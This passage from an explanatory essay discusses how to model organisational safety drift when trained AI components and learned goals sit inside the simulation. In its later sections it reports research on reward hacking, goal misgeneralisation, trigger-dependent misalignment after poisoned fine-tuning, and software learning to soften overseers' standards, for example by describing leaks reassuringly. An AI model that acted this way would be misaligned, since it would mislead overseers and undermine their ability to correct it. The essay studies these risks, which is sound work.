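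The modeller can't tell from the earlier schedules which goal the software has. She can run the simulation once for each candidate, but she has to judge for herself how likely each one is. Morecroft's test doesn't help, because it checks a rule against a purpose the modeller already knows, and the earlier schedules make sense for both goals.

Even the parameters of a known model are hard to infer from its behaviour. *Expectation Formation and Parameter Estimation in Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (Radzicki, 2004) describes experiments from the 1970s and early 1980s in which system dynamics researchers ran models with known parameters, treated the output as real data and tried to recover the parameters statistically. A little noise in the measurements or the equations usually prevented this. A later re-examination reached a more optimistic conclusion and attributed the difficulty mainly to one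 type of time delay. The original researchers had written the models themselves, whereas someone studying a learned goal doesn't know what form it takes, let alone its parameters.

### The Lucas critique

An older objection to fixed rules comes from economics. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that rules estimated from people's behaviour under one policy may fail once the policy changes, because people will reconsider what is best for them. The usual example is inflation, which in past data tended to be high when unemployment was low. Some forecasting models assumed that a government could therefore reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. But once workers and firms expect higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the gain in employment disappears.

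Marais and Leveson report a similar case in safety. When the US Federal Aviation Administration gave pilots immunity from prosecution for near-collisions they reported, the number of reports tripled. When it later withdrew the immunity, reports fell to about a sixth. A modeller who had estimated the reporting rate while the immunity was in force would have greatly overestimated it afterwards. The NASA simulations are open to the same objection, since the modellers learned how staff behaved under the existing structure and then simulated them under an Independent Technical Authority.

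Lucas's followers would model people's aims and recalculate the best decision rule for each new policy, so the modeller does not have to invent one. But according to Sterman (1989), in *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*, investment theories that take this approach assume that managers know their firm's costs and the probability of every possible event, and have the ability and time to solve the resulting problem. Experiments on how people decide contradict these assumptions.

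System dynamics modellers can reply that rules of thumb change slowly. Morecroft says that routines give an organisation momentum. For example, a firm that sets its prices by adding cost inflation to last year's prices may keep doing so after its competitors change theirs. Many modellers also learn the rules by interviewing the people who use them, as Radzicki describes, instead of inferring them from past statistics. A rule learned this way is less likely to be merely a by-product of the old policy, but people can still change it later. The reply therefore works best for habits that people have little reason to reconsider. The pilots had a strong reason to reconsider theirs, because reporting a near-collision could now lead to prosecution.

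The reply holds for a trained component only between retrainings. The network's rule stays fixed until the developers retrain it, and then it can change everywhere at once. If the plant's managers halved the penalty for pump failures, thirty human planners would probably adjust one by one over several months, and some would refuse. Software retrained over a weekend could follow a different schedule at every site on Monday. A modeller who kept the old rule would be making the mistake that Lucas described.

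Lucas's remedy, recalculating the best decision rule after a policy change, is more realistic for software than for people, because training does push software towards a higher score. But training only finds a rule that scores well in the situations it covers, and that rule may not be the best one for the plant's new conditions. If the software has a learned goal, recalculating the best way to earn the training reward could also give the wrong prediction. To predict the effects of a policy change, the modeller therefore has to simulate the retraining, or at least its results.

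### Leveson's lessons applied to AI

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven lessons from Leveson's work to organisations that use AI, but does not build a simulation. One lesson is Rasmussen's point that systems tend to migrate towards higher risk. Dobbe proposes countering this migration with audits, accident investigations and reporting systems. Another is that a reliable component is not enough for safety, because harm also depends on how people use it.

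His example is software that predicts crime. Even if its developers remove some bias from its output, police who already concentrate on certain neighbourhoods will keep making more arrests there. If the developers then retrain the software on those arrests, it can relearn the bias. The software's task of predicting recorded crime can stay the same while the records change, so a drift model could represent this loop with a fixed training reward and changing data.

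Dobbe also adopts Leveson's process model and lists four conditions for controlling a process safely. The controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints it must enforce, a way to affect the process, a way to observe its state, and a model of how it behaves. Dobbe applies these conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly on the basis of an automated risk classification. The system used illegitimate inputs, did not account for how a false accusation affects a family, and had no safeguards against false accusations.

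The goal in this scheme is what the designers require of the controller. Dobbe warns that a training reward compresses many dangerous situations into a single score without specifying any of them, and that relying on the AI component alone to respect safety constraints is dangerous. But he doesn't model how training forms the component's objective, or how that objective might change or differ from the reward.

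Much of his advice applies whatever the scheduling software's objective is. For example, an independent device can shut down an overheating pump regardless of that objective. The objective matters more for predicting whether the plant will drift, because the software's schedules influence how often the device has to act, and a long run without a shutdown may persuade managers that they no longer need it.

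## Can a component trained on a fixed reward be put inside?

Yes, the plant's modeller can train the scheduling software inside the simulation if she knows the training reward and procedure. She can then see how its schedules affect the pumps. Researchers have trained simulated decision-makers this way for more than twenty years, mostly in models of supply chains and markets rather than safety.

### A trained player in the beer game

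The beer game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s, is a classic system dynamics model. The players act as a retailer, a warehouse, a distributor and a manufacturer in a chain that supplies beer to customers. Each week, every player decides how much to order from the next one up the chain. Orders and shipments take weeks to arrive, the players can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. The team tries to keep down the total cost of holding stock and filling orders late.

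A player who runs short tends to order extra, then overlook the beer already on its way and order extra again. Small changes in customer demand therefore grow into large swings further up the chain, a pattern supply-chain researchers call the bullwhip effect. In 1989 Sterman published a formula for how people place these orders, including their overreactions.

In 2002 Giannoccaro and Pontrandolfo applied reinforcement learning, training by trial and error on a reward, to a three-player version of the beer game. Their players shared information about stocks, which the game normally forbids. *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game* (Oroojlooyjadid, Nazari and colleagues, 2017) kept that rule and replaced one of the four players with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the eventual cost of each possible action.

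The network's state, meaning the information it acts on, included the player's stock or backlog, beer on order, incoming orders and arriving shipments over the past five or ten weeks. Its action was to order the amount just requested from it, plus or minus a few units. Its reward was the player's weekly cost, which it was trained to reduce.

Suppose the network estimates that ordering one extra unit will lead to a total cost of 30. It places the order, pays 4 this week, and its lowest cost estimate from the new position is 20. The better estimate is now 24, so training moves the network's estimate from 30 towards 24. At first the network chose orders at random 90% of the time, to find out what they lead to. This share fell to 10% over as many as 60,000 practice games.

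Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues had to adjust the reward because in some versions of the game, including the simplest one they tested, only the retailer pays for running out of beer. They pointed out that the other players, if trained only on their own costs, would learn to order nothing. After each practice game, they therefore added a multiple of the three teammates' average cost to the network's recorded costs. They tried several multiples to find values large enough that the network didn't ignore its teammates but small enough that it didn't neglect its own stock.

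#### What one trained player changed

The other three players followed fixed rules. In some games they used a base-stock rule, ordering enough to bring stock and incoming beer, minus unfilled orders, up to a set level. This rule is the best one when everyone follows it. In the simplest version of the game, the network came within 2.3% of its cost on average. The network did not quite follow a base-stock rule itself, but nobody could have known this from the costs.

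In other games, the teammates used Sterman's formula for human behaviour. When all four players used it, the average total cost was 45.13. The table shows the cost when one player used something else.

| Player replaced | Total cost with a base-stock rule | Total cost with the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 36.52 | 35.14 |
| Warehouse | 33.27 | 25.72 |
| Distributor | 33.04 | 18.25 |
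| Manufacturer | 31.52 | 6.64 |

The manufacturer's own cost was close to zero under either rule, so almost all of the saving went to its teammates. A modeller who looked only at the manufacturer's costs would have concluded that training made no difference.

The advantage was smaller in some other versions. When the teammates ordered at random, the network's costs were 6% higher than a base-stock player's under one pattern of demand and 7% to 23% lower under two others.

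### Language models in all four seats

The 2017 network could only play the beer game. More recent experiments use language models, which have behaviours from earlier training that the modeller did not write or choose. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) uses the models to represent people who differ in how deeply they reason about the rest of the supply chain. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) put the models in charge of ordering and compared them with more than 100 students who had played the same game.

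Without special training, GPT-5 mini ran a chain at 33% lower cost than the student teams, and the much smaller Qwen-3 4B ran one at 77% lower cost. But costs varied widely over 30 runs with identical customers and instructions, with a standard deviation of 26% of the average cost for Qwen-3 4B, 45% for GPT-5 mini and 52% for Llama 4 Maverick.

The variation grew over time and up the chain, even when customers bought exactly four units every week. One odd order changes the next player's stock, which changes that player's next order. Long and colleagues call this growing variation the "agent bullwhip". Using the most common of 10 or even 100 answers from the model did not remove it, which suggests that the model lacked a stable ordering rule rather than that it made occasional errors. A single run of a simulation containing a language model is therefore weak evidence, even if every other equation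 is deterministic.

Long and colleagues then trained Qwen-3 4B on simulated games with random demand. The average cost fell by 40%, from 1,585 to 952, and the standard deviation fell to 13% of the average. The worst run cost 1,353 instead of 2,847. Putting a spending limit on the untrained model reduced the standard deviation to 12% of the average, but lowered the average cost by only 22%.

The successful training used one network for all four players. When Long and colleagues trained four separate networks, each on its own player's costs, the chain did worse than with no training. They attribute this to the lack of system-wide feedback. But the best of the four rewards they tried with the shared network scored each order on that player's own later costs. Learning from all four players' experience may therefore have mattered more than a system-wide reward.

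### High prices that nobody programmed

Simulated markets provide a clearer case of unintended behaviour than the beer game, where the modellers wanted the low costs that training produced. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) describes algorithmic collusion as independent pricing algorithms learning to charge more than the competitive price, and credits Calvano and colleagues (2020) with making it a subject of heated discussion. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) lists their study among the experiments in which learning algorithms reached prices above the single-round Nash equilibrium, at which no firm could gain by changing only its own price.

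For example, suppose two petrol stations each choose a high or low price every morning. Each earns 8 if both choose high and 5 if both choose low. If only one chooses low, it takes most of the customers and earns 10, while the other earns 2. On any single day, the low price earns more whatever the other station does.

Now suppose both stations charge the high price if yesterday's prices were the same, and the low price if they differed. A station that undercuts its rival gains 2 that day but loses 3 the next, when both charge the low price. Neither station has a reason to undercut, so prices stay high. This rule involves no agreement between the stations, and each station's only reward is its own profit.

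Training can produce this rule. A revised version of *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) reports a 2025 proof by Bertrand and colleagues that Q-learners which remember one previous round converge to it in games of this type. Q-learning updates estimates in the same way as the beer game network, but can keep them in a simple table. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) finds that high prices emerge among Q-learners with a positive probability, and then persist forever, without communication, shared data or instructions to collude.

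A pricing algorithm's behaviour depends on how it learns as well as on its reward. *Learning to Charge More* cites work in which algorithms that learn only from the prices they charge can keep prices close to monopoly levels, while algorithms that also calculate what other prices would have earned end up competing. Both kinds seek profit, so a modeller could not predict the outcome from the training reward alone.

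How far this applies to real markets is less certain. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that most of the experiments use Q-learning, although there is no evidence that real sellers widely use it. It also cites a study in which enough random exploration removed the collusion. On the other hand, *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* cites experiments in which language models also reached high prices, though small changes to the prompt substantially altered the results. It also cites a study of German petrol stations that found margins 9% to 28% higher after the stations adopted algorithmic pricing. This evidence comes from a real market, but higher margins alone don't show that the software learned to collude.

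### Learning as an equation

A modeller can sometimes replace the training algorithm inside a simulation with an equation for how behaviour changes on average. Suppose the plant's software chooses each day between postponing an inspection, which earns a reward of 0.8, and carrying it out, which earns 0.6. It postpones with probability x, which starts at 0.1.

One of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning, called Cross learning, makes whatever the software just did more likely, in proportion to the reward. With a learning rate of 0.1, the two possible changes are:

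- after postponing, x rises by 0.1 × 0.8 × (1 − x), or 0.072
- after inspecting, x falls by 0.1 × 0.6 × x, or 0.006.

Postponing happens 10% of the time, so the average change is 0.1 × 0.072 − 0.9 × 0.006 = 0.0018. With α for the learning rate, and r_p and r_i for the rewards from postponing and inspecting, the same calculation for any x gives

dx/dt = α x (1 − x) (r_p − r_i).

This is the replicator equation from the study of evolution, for two actions. With more actions, the probability of each one grows in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. Börgers and Sarin showed that Cross learning approaches this equation in continuous time, as Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2018) recount in *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*.

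A system dynamics modeller can treat x as another stock. In the example, x passes 50% after about 110 decisions and 90% after about 220. The modeller can also let the rewards depend on the rest of the model. If postponing inspections lets the pumps wear out, and worn pumps reduce the reward for postponing, the model has a balancing loop with a delay, and the plant's practice may swing back and forth.

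#### What the average leaves out

According to the equation, the software always ends up postponing. But each time it inspects, x shrinks by 6%, so a run of early inspections can keep it from ever postponing. In this example, about 18% of learners never postpone, although postponing brings a higher reward. The average is a reasonable guide to many small learners, but a poor one to a single program that controls every site.

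Barfuss and colleagues extended the approach to environments that change in response to what the learners do. In each state of the environment, their equation updates the probability of an action, x_a, in discrete steps:

new x_a = x_a exp(k D_a) / Σ x_b exp(k D_b).

The sum is over all available actions. D_a measures how much better action a turned out than the learner had estimated, counting both the immediate reward and the value of the state it leads to. k combines the learning rate with how strongly the learner favours the action that looks best. Barfuss and colleagues remove chance by assuming that the learners interact infinitely many times before each update.

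They tried three learning algorithms on a game based on penalty kicks. The goalkeeper wins by choosing the same side as the kicker, and one player's choices determine when the two swap roles. When the players cared little about the future and learned slowly, Q-learning and SARSA, a close relative, settled after about 600 steps on choosing each side half the time. When they learned fast, both algorithms overshot this point and cycled around it. A third algorithm, actor-critic learning, appeared chaotic in most settings, meaning that tiny differences in starting behaviour grew until the later paths had little in common. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, nearly all the learners settled into stable behaviour.

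The pattern in these games depended on the learning algorithm and its settings. The games had two players, two actions and two states, so they don't show how often larger systems cycle. Barfuss and colleagues did not compare their equations with noisy learning, and they cite earlier research in which noise itself produced oscillations.

Two other assumptions fit safety drift poorly. The learners can see the true state of the environment, whereas nobody in a drifting organisation can see exactly where the safety boundary lies. The environment can also eventually leave any state, which rules out a fatal accident, or a collapse like the one in Rudolph and Repenning's overload model, where a crew past the tipping point never recovers.

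### When software learns from its own effects

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when developers repeatedly retrain a model on data that its own predictions have changed. Dobbe's crime-prediction software, which learns from arrests that it helped to cause, is another example. Training optimises the same score throughout, even though the data change.

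In the simplest case, suppose 1% of the borrowers would default at the bank's lowest interest rate. Each percentage point of predicted defaults makes the bank raise its rates enough to cause e additional points. After each round, the developers retrain the model to predict the default rate they have just seen:

next prediction = 1 + e × last prediction.

With e = 0.5, the successive predictions are 0%, 1%, 1.5%, 1.75% and so on, approaching 2%. Once the model predicts 2%, 2% of borrowers default, and retraining no longer changes the prediction. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. An auditor would find its predictions accurate, even though they cause half of the defaults.

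With e = 1.1, the predictions run 0%, 1%, 2.1%, 3.3%, 4.6% and grow without limit. The prediction passes 100% at the 26th retraining, so in reality something else would have to change. This growth is hard to spot early, because both banks predict 1% after one retraining, and 1.5% and 2.1% after two.

#### When retraining settles down

The general condition concerns the loss, the error score that training minimises. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

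ε < γ / β.

Here ε limits how far the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The loss must curve upwards by at least γ everywhere, which gives it a single lowest point. The constant β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the parameters or the data. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If the bank uses half the squared error as its loss, γ and β are both 1, and the condition is that e is below 1.

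If any part of the condition fails, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. A plant could behave like this if crews prevented failures by inspecting every pump after a warning, but relaxed when there was no warning. Successive models would then alternate between predicting 1 and 0 forever, each wrong because the crews had responded to its prediction.

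Later work relaxes the condition in some cases. In *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), the data respond only partly to the model, which reduces the multiplier. In the bank example, removing a fifth of the response would lower e from 1.1 to 0.88, and the predictions would settle at about 8.3% instead of growing without limit. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows how to reach stable models for some losses that lack the required curvature.

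A stable model can still perform badly, even by its own measure. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable models lie close to the best one when the loss is not too sensitive to the data. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which retraining converges to the worst possible model, judged by its errors on the data it causes. A drift modeller therefore needs to check both whether retraining converges and how good the resulting model is.

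The basic theory from Perdomo and colleagues also assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data, regardless of what happened before. But in a plant, the same inspection schedule leads to few failures when the pumps are new and many after years of neglect. System dynamics is well suited to adding this history, because it can represent accumulated wear as a stock. However, the modeller can then no longer rely on the simple condition and has to run the simulation.

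### The cost of training, and errors that training finds

Training takes far longer than solving a few equations. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues needed about two days of processor time to train one network, and 329 days for the 140 training runs used to choose good settings. In principle, they had to train again whenever costs or other features of the game changed. Starting from an already trained network made the whole process about 17 times faster, but usually led to somewhat higher costs in the game.

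Safety modellers often run a simulation many times with varied inputs. Leveson's group did 200 runs to test the Independent Technical Authority, and Stroeve and colleagues did 8,000 for air traffic control. Training a new network in every run, at two days each, would take more than a year of processor time for the 200 runs and over 40 years for the 8,000. Faster or parallel computers would shorten the wait. A modeller could also train one policy on many versions of the organisation, but that policy may behave differently from one trained at a single plant.

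Training can also exploit errors in the simulation. Suppose a modeller draws a lookup table for how schedule pressure increases workers' mistakes. She stops at twice the normal pressure, because nobody she interviewed had seen more, and the program uses the table's last value for anything higher. A simulated manager who follows a written rule may never go that far, but a trained manager rewarded for finishing on time could learn to apply ten times the normal pressure, because in the simulation this speeds up the work and causes no more mistakes than twice the normal pressure does. The beer game players who would order nothing are a different problem, because there the simulation was right and the reward was badly chosen.

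Extreme-input tests, like those run on NASA's Exploration model, would catch some of these errors. But training tries far more combinations than a human tester, and it favours any error that raises the reward. A policy that exploits such an error can also look like a real finding about drift, since real software might learn to exploit a gap in a plant's rules in much the same way. To tell a modelling error from a real finding, the modeller has to trace how the policy earns its reward and ask people at the plant whether the same thing could happen there.

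## Can a component whose objective is itself trained be put inside?

If developers keep retraining the plant software's reward model, the modeller can represent this with one more stock, provided she knows what changes the supervisors' judgements. A learned goal is harder to include because it may not have affected anything the plant has recorded. Researchers have simulated changing objectives since the early 1990s, beginning with artificial creatures.

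### Evolved rewards

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, simulated a population of creatures that each inherited two neural networks. One chose the creature's actions, and the other evaluated its situation. During its life, a creature learned to act in ways that led to better evaluations. Natural selection, rather than a programmer, shaped those evaluations and therefore what the survivors learned to pursue. A creature that inherited a high rating for dangerous situations would learn to seek them out and probably die early. Populations were more likely to last to the end of the simulation with both learning and evolution than with either alone.

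*Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (Batali and Grundy, 1996) argued that an animal's way of evaluating its actions has to evolve along with the actions. In the simulation in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), each agent inherits a reward function from its parent and learns from the rewards it gives. The agent's age and energy determine whether it reproduces or dies.

An evolved reward can differ from what it evolved to promote. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) showed that even in simple problems, agents can do better at the designer's task when they learn from a different reward. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues) later defined the best reward as the one that leads to the most evolutionary success across a range of environments. A different reward can help because agents have limited experience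 and computing power. For example, if pumps fail once a year, software will learn much faster from a daily reward for completed inspections than from the failures.

In these simulations, the objective is a variable like any other. The modeller writes the rule by which it changes, and the computer calculates the results. This is easier than modelling the plant, first because the test is always survival, whereas supervisors can change their minds. Second, the creature's evaluations come from a separate network that the modeller can read at any time, whereas scheduling software may have no separate part that contains its goal.

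### One plant, three objectives

An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Software decides how hard a plant runs its pumps. The intensity x is a share of full capacity, and the safety boundary is at 0.8, though nobody at the plant knows this. More intensity brings more output but also more harm, such as leaks and minor injuries. The training reward is

x − (w/2) x²,

where w is the weight on harm. An extra unit of intensity adds 1 to the reward through output and subtracts w x through harm. These balance at x = 1/w, and the example assumes that training finds this point.

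Suppose first that the reward never changes. With w at 1.6, the software keeps the pumps at 0.625, well short of the boundary.

Now suppose the developers use a reward model trained on supervisors' judgements. After each cycle without an incident, the supervisors put 5% less weight on harm, and the developers then retrain the reward model and the software. The intensity rises from 0.625 to 0.658, 0.693, 0.729, 0.767 and 0.808, crossing the boundary at the fifth retraining. This is the familiar eroding goal, except that retraining passes the supervisors' lower weight on harm to the software.

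This can happen even if the supervisors never state a weight. When w is 1.6, supervisors comparing a schedule at 0.6 with one at 0.7 slightly prefer 0.6, which scores 0.312 against 0.308. After w falls by 5% just once, they slightly prefer 0.7. Their answers to this one question would then train the reward model to favour a more intense schedule, although the supervisors might not notice that their standard had moved.

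Finally, suppose that the reward stays fixed but the software has learned to avoid only recorded harm. If the plant records a share q of all harm, the software puts a weight of 1.6q on harm instead of 1.6. The plant recorded everything during training, so q was 1 and the software chose 0.625, as it would have if it had learned to avoid all harm. Then contractors take over some of the work and don't log small leaks, so q falls to 0.7 and the software moves to 0.893, far beyond the boundary. Recorded harm rises by 43%, while actual harm roughly doubles.

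The jump happens because the software is a learned optimizer, which works out a new best action when conditions change. A policy that had only learned to run the pumps at 0.625 would not react to the missing records.

To include the slipping standard, the modeller adds one stock, w, and a rule for how w falls, and can estimate that rule by watching supervisors. The learned goal requires a number for how closely the software follows the record rather than the harm itself. The modeller cannot estimate this number from the training records, because every value gives the same schedule when q is 1.

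### Do overseers become more lenient?

The 5% slip assumes that quiet periods make supervisors more lenient. Evidence from people who judge AI systems shows that their standards shift, but they can become either stricter or more lenient.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed language models. Voters can pick the better answer, declare a tie or say that both are bad. The study kept only pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. It also rose among votes from the same network address, which suggests that individual voters became stricter, probably because they had got used to better models. But when voters chose between the two models,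 how often the stronger one won showed no trend in 2024.

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) reports movement in the other direction. People rated a second round of AI-generated research ideas 0.29 points higher than the first. But they also rated an unchanged control idea 0.44 points higher the second time, and correcting for this removed the apparent improvement.

Neither study concerns people who supervise dangerous equipment. Chatbot voters see a bad answer immediately, whereas a plant supervisor who approves a risky schedule usually sees nothing go wrong. She could become stricter about visible faults but more lenient about risks that have never materialised. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a loop much closer to the invented plant. People who have to approve an AI agent's actions repeatedly get tired and stop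 paying close attention. Developers may then train the agent on feedback from this weakened oversight, which reinforces the problem. Mitchell and colleagues base their argument for this loop on automation research and describe it as potential. Nobody has yet measured its speed, and a drift model would need that figure.

Asking supervisors only for comparisons, as Chen's results may seem to suggest, should help if supervisors' threshold for calling a schedule acceptable changes. But it won't help if they come to care less about harm relative to output, because that changes their comparisons too, as it did for the schedules at 0.6 and 0.7.

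#### What retraining can and cannot correct

Retraining a reward model can also reduce overoptimisation, in which software learns to score well on the reward model without doing what people want. Developers collect new judgements of what the software now does and retrain the reward model on them. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of this on small language models. Overoptimisation decreased over the rounds, though some remained. Keeping the judgements from every round worked much better than using only the latest.

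A large, fixed reward model stood in for the human judges in this experiment, so the standard did not change. Retraining brought the smaller reward models closer to that standard. If the standard drifts, better retraining will make the reward models follow the drift more closely.

Keeping old judgements could still slow the software's drift at the plant. If the reward model averages the weights from all the rounds so far, the software crosses the boundary at the eleventh retraining instead of the fifth. The supervisors become lenient just as quickly, but their early, stricter judgements still count toward the average.

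A fixed reference can show that the standard has moved. The plant could ask supervisors to judge the same ten old schedules before every retraining. If the supervisors accept more of these schedules than they did last year, the developers know that the supervisors have changed. Chen and colleagues tested a correction of this kind by estimating the monthly drift for each model from votes on other unchanged models. Subtracting this drift reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also says that external reference points for automated evaluation must be frozen and independent of training.

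#### When the software can influence the standard

So far, the supervisors' standard has slipped by itself. Software might also learn to change it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add this possibility to the usual mathematical description of a decision problem. Their rule for what happens next is

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

It gives the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person's standard moves to θ′, given the current state s, the current standard θ and the system's action a. In the plant, θ is the weight w, and s could include the wear on the pumps.

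In their example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He would rate this at −100 at first, but at +100 once he believes the theories. If his standard at each moment determines the reward, a system that plans more than two steps ahead gets the most reward by converting him.

The plant's software has a milder version of the same incentive. Its best possible score is 1/(2w), which rises from 0.313 under the original standard to 0.404 after five slips. So if developers train it on approval over many cycles, training could favour anything that makes supervisors worry less, such as describing leaks reassuringly.

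Adding the standard to the model does not settle whose judgement should count. Running the pumps at 0.808 scores 0.404 under the latest standard but 0.286 under the first. Always using the first standard is not a general solution, because it locks in any mistakes the supervisors made at the start. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose and find that each either encourages unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. A drift modeller can avoid part of this dispute because she mainly wants to know whether the plant crosses 0.8, the point at which the pumps fail regardless of what the supervisors think.

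### Inferring a goal from behaviour

A modeller cannot determine the software's goal from its schedules alone, however long they study them. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, have known about this problem since a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour equally good, so it fits any schedule.

More varied observations can remove some of this ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a kind that they cannot remove. They separate a reward R from a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy π:

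p(R) = π.

They show that for any policy and any reward, some planner would produce that policy from that reward. Suppose the software runs the pumps at 0.625. Its reward might be for avoiding failures, with a planner that pursues that reward well. Its reward might instead be for causing failures, with a planner so bad that it always does the opposite. Or its planner might follow a fixed routine whatever the reward. All three can produce the same schedule in every situation.

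Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour does not reveal its goal, because absurd explanations are among the simplest. A planner that always returns the observed policy needs no information beyond the policy itself. Reversing both the goal and the planner also gives an explanation about as simple as the sensible one. An observer therefore has to assume something about how well the agent plans, and cannot prove that assumption from behaviour.

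This matters less for prediction than it may seem. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the agent's whole policy and is trying to infer its true preferences. If the modeller knew what the software would do in every situation, she could simulate it without settling its true preferences. Her difficulty is that she has seen what it does in only some situations.

In the invented plant, a trial could help tell two learned objectives apart. If the developers hid 10% of the harm from the software's records, software whose objective counts all harm would stay at 0.625, while software whose objective counts only recorded harm would move to 0.694. But somebody would have to suspect that records matter before running this trial, and the software might instead have learned to respond to the age of the pumps, the season or the name of the shift manager.

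### Experiments on learned goals

The red-door maze and similar examples were mostly thought experiments until 2021, when Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced the effect in trained agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the video game CoinRun, an agent avoids obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

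In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening them. Keys were scarce in training, so it made sense to collect every one. When keys became plentiful, the agent still often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests. The reward had not changed, but the agent had come to pursue a once useful intermediate step for its own sake. Something similar could happen in a drifting organisation, where a shortage that shaped the training may have ended years ago.

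When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent was much more likely to pursue it. This suggests that the plant's developers could reduce the risk with little effort by including some periods of incomplete records in the training. But they again have to know which feature to vary. The game already generated a different level each time, and that variety in other features did not prevent the problem.

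The training method also affects whether a component keeps the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training for the best average reward with training to limit regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible one. Suppose the plant's records are incomplete on 1% of training days. Software whose goal is to reduce only recorded harm loses 0.057 of a possible 0.313 on each of those days, but only 0.0006 on average, which training may easily fail to correct. Training against the worst case uses the full 0.057. The paper proves that the wrong goal can remain after approximate training for the average, but not after approximate training against the worst expected regret. In simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust, although they did not always find the policy the theory describes.

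#### Language models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes an imperfectly specified goal from a wrong lesson drawn from the training data, and illustrates the second with the coin experiment. Similar problems appear in language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), researchers trained models on questions whose correct answer was always labelled A. The reward was accurate for every question, but the models learned to favour that position. Further training on unbiased questions reversed this preference unevenly.

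Training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can change behaviour elsewhere. Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code, and it began to give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. In work on Anthropic's training methods, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) later studied the related problem of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the intended task. They found that a model's misbehaviour could depend on context even after further training on human feedback.

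In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) examined why ordinary tests might miss such behaviour. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to the standard test questions. It behaved normally when someone said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the road trip was changed to a fishing trip.

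They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When 20% of the mix was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to standard questions were misaligned. Asking the model to format its answer as code raised this to 22.3%. A model trained on insecure code still sometimes misbehaved under such cues after further training on 10,000 examples of good conversation.

These results don't show that the models had a goal and were planning towards it, because a collection of learned, context-dependent habits could produce the same answers. The experiments were also small and deliberately artificial, as Dubiński and colleagues say. For a drift modeller, though, the practical problem is much the same either way. The cue corresponds to the incomplete records at the plant. A model can pass a test that lacks the cue, and the organisation can later drift into conditions where the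 cue is common.

### Can a goal be a set of stocks?

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) gives the best evidence that a modeller could represent learned goals with state variables. Brown and Young trained 298 agents to find objects in small mazes. Each object had a colour and a shape, and some agents trained on one object and then on another. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, in 276 combinations, and recorded which object it reached first.

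The agents were fairly consistent, even in combinations they had never encountered. In about 90% of held-out test cases, giving each object a single score correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Values from the first stage of training persisted after the second.

Brown and Young represented this with ten numbers, one for each colour or shape an object could have, although each agent's network had 4.8 million parameters. Training raises the numbers for the current target's features until the agent values that target enough.

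A simplified calculation shows how this creates a memory. Suppose an agent has to value its target at 4, every feature starts at 0, and the agent learns all features equally fast. Training on a red cross raises red and cross to 2 each. When the agent then starts training on a black cross, it already values the object at 2 because of its shape, so black and cross gain only 1 each. The agent now values red at 2 and black at 1, so it will tend to choose a red ring over a black one, although its latest target was black.

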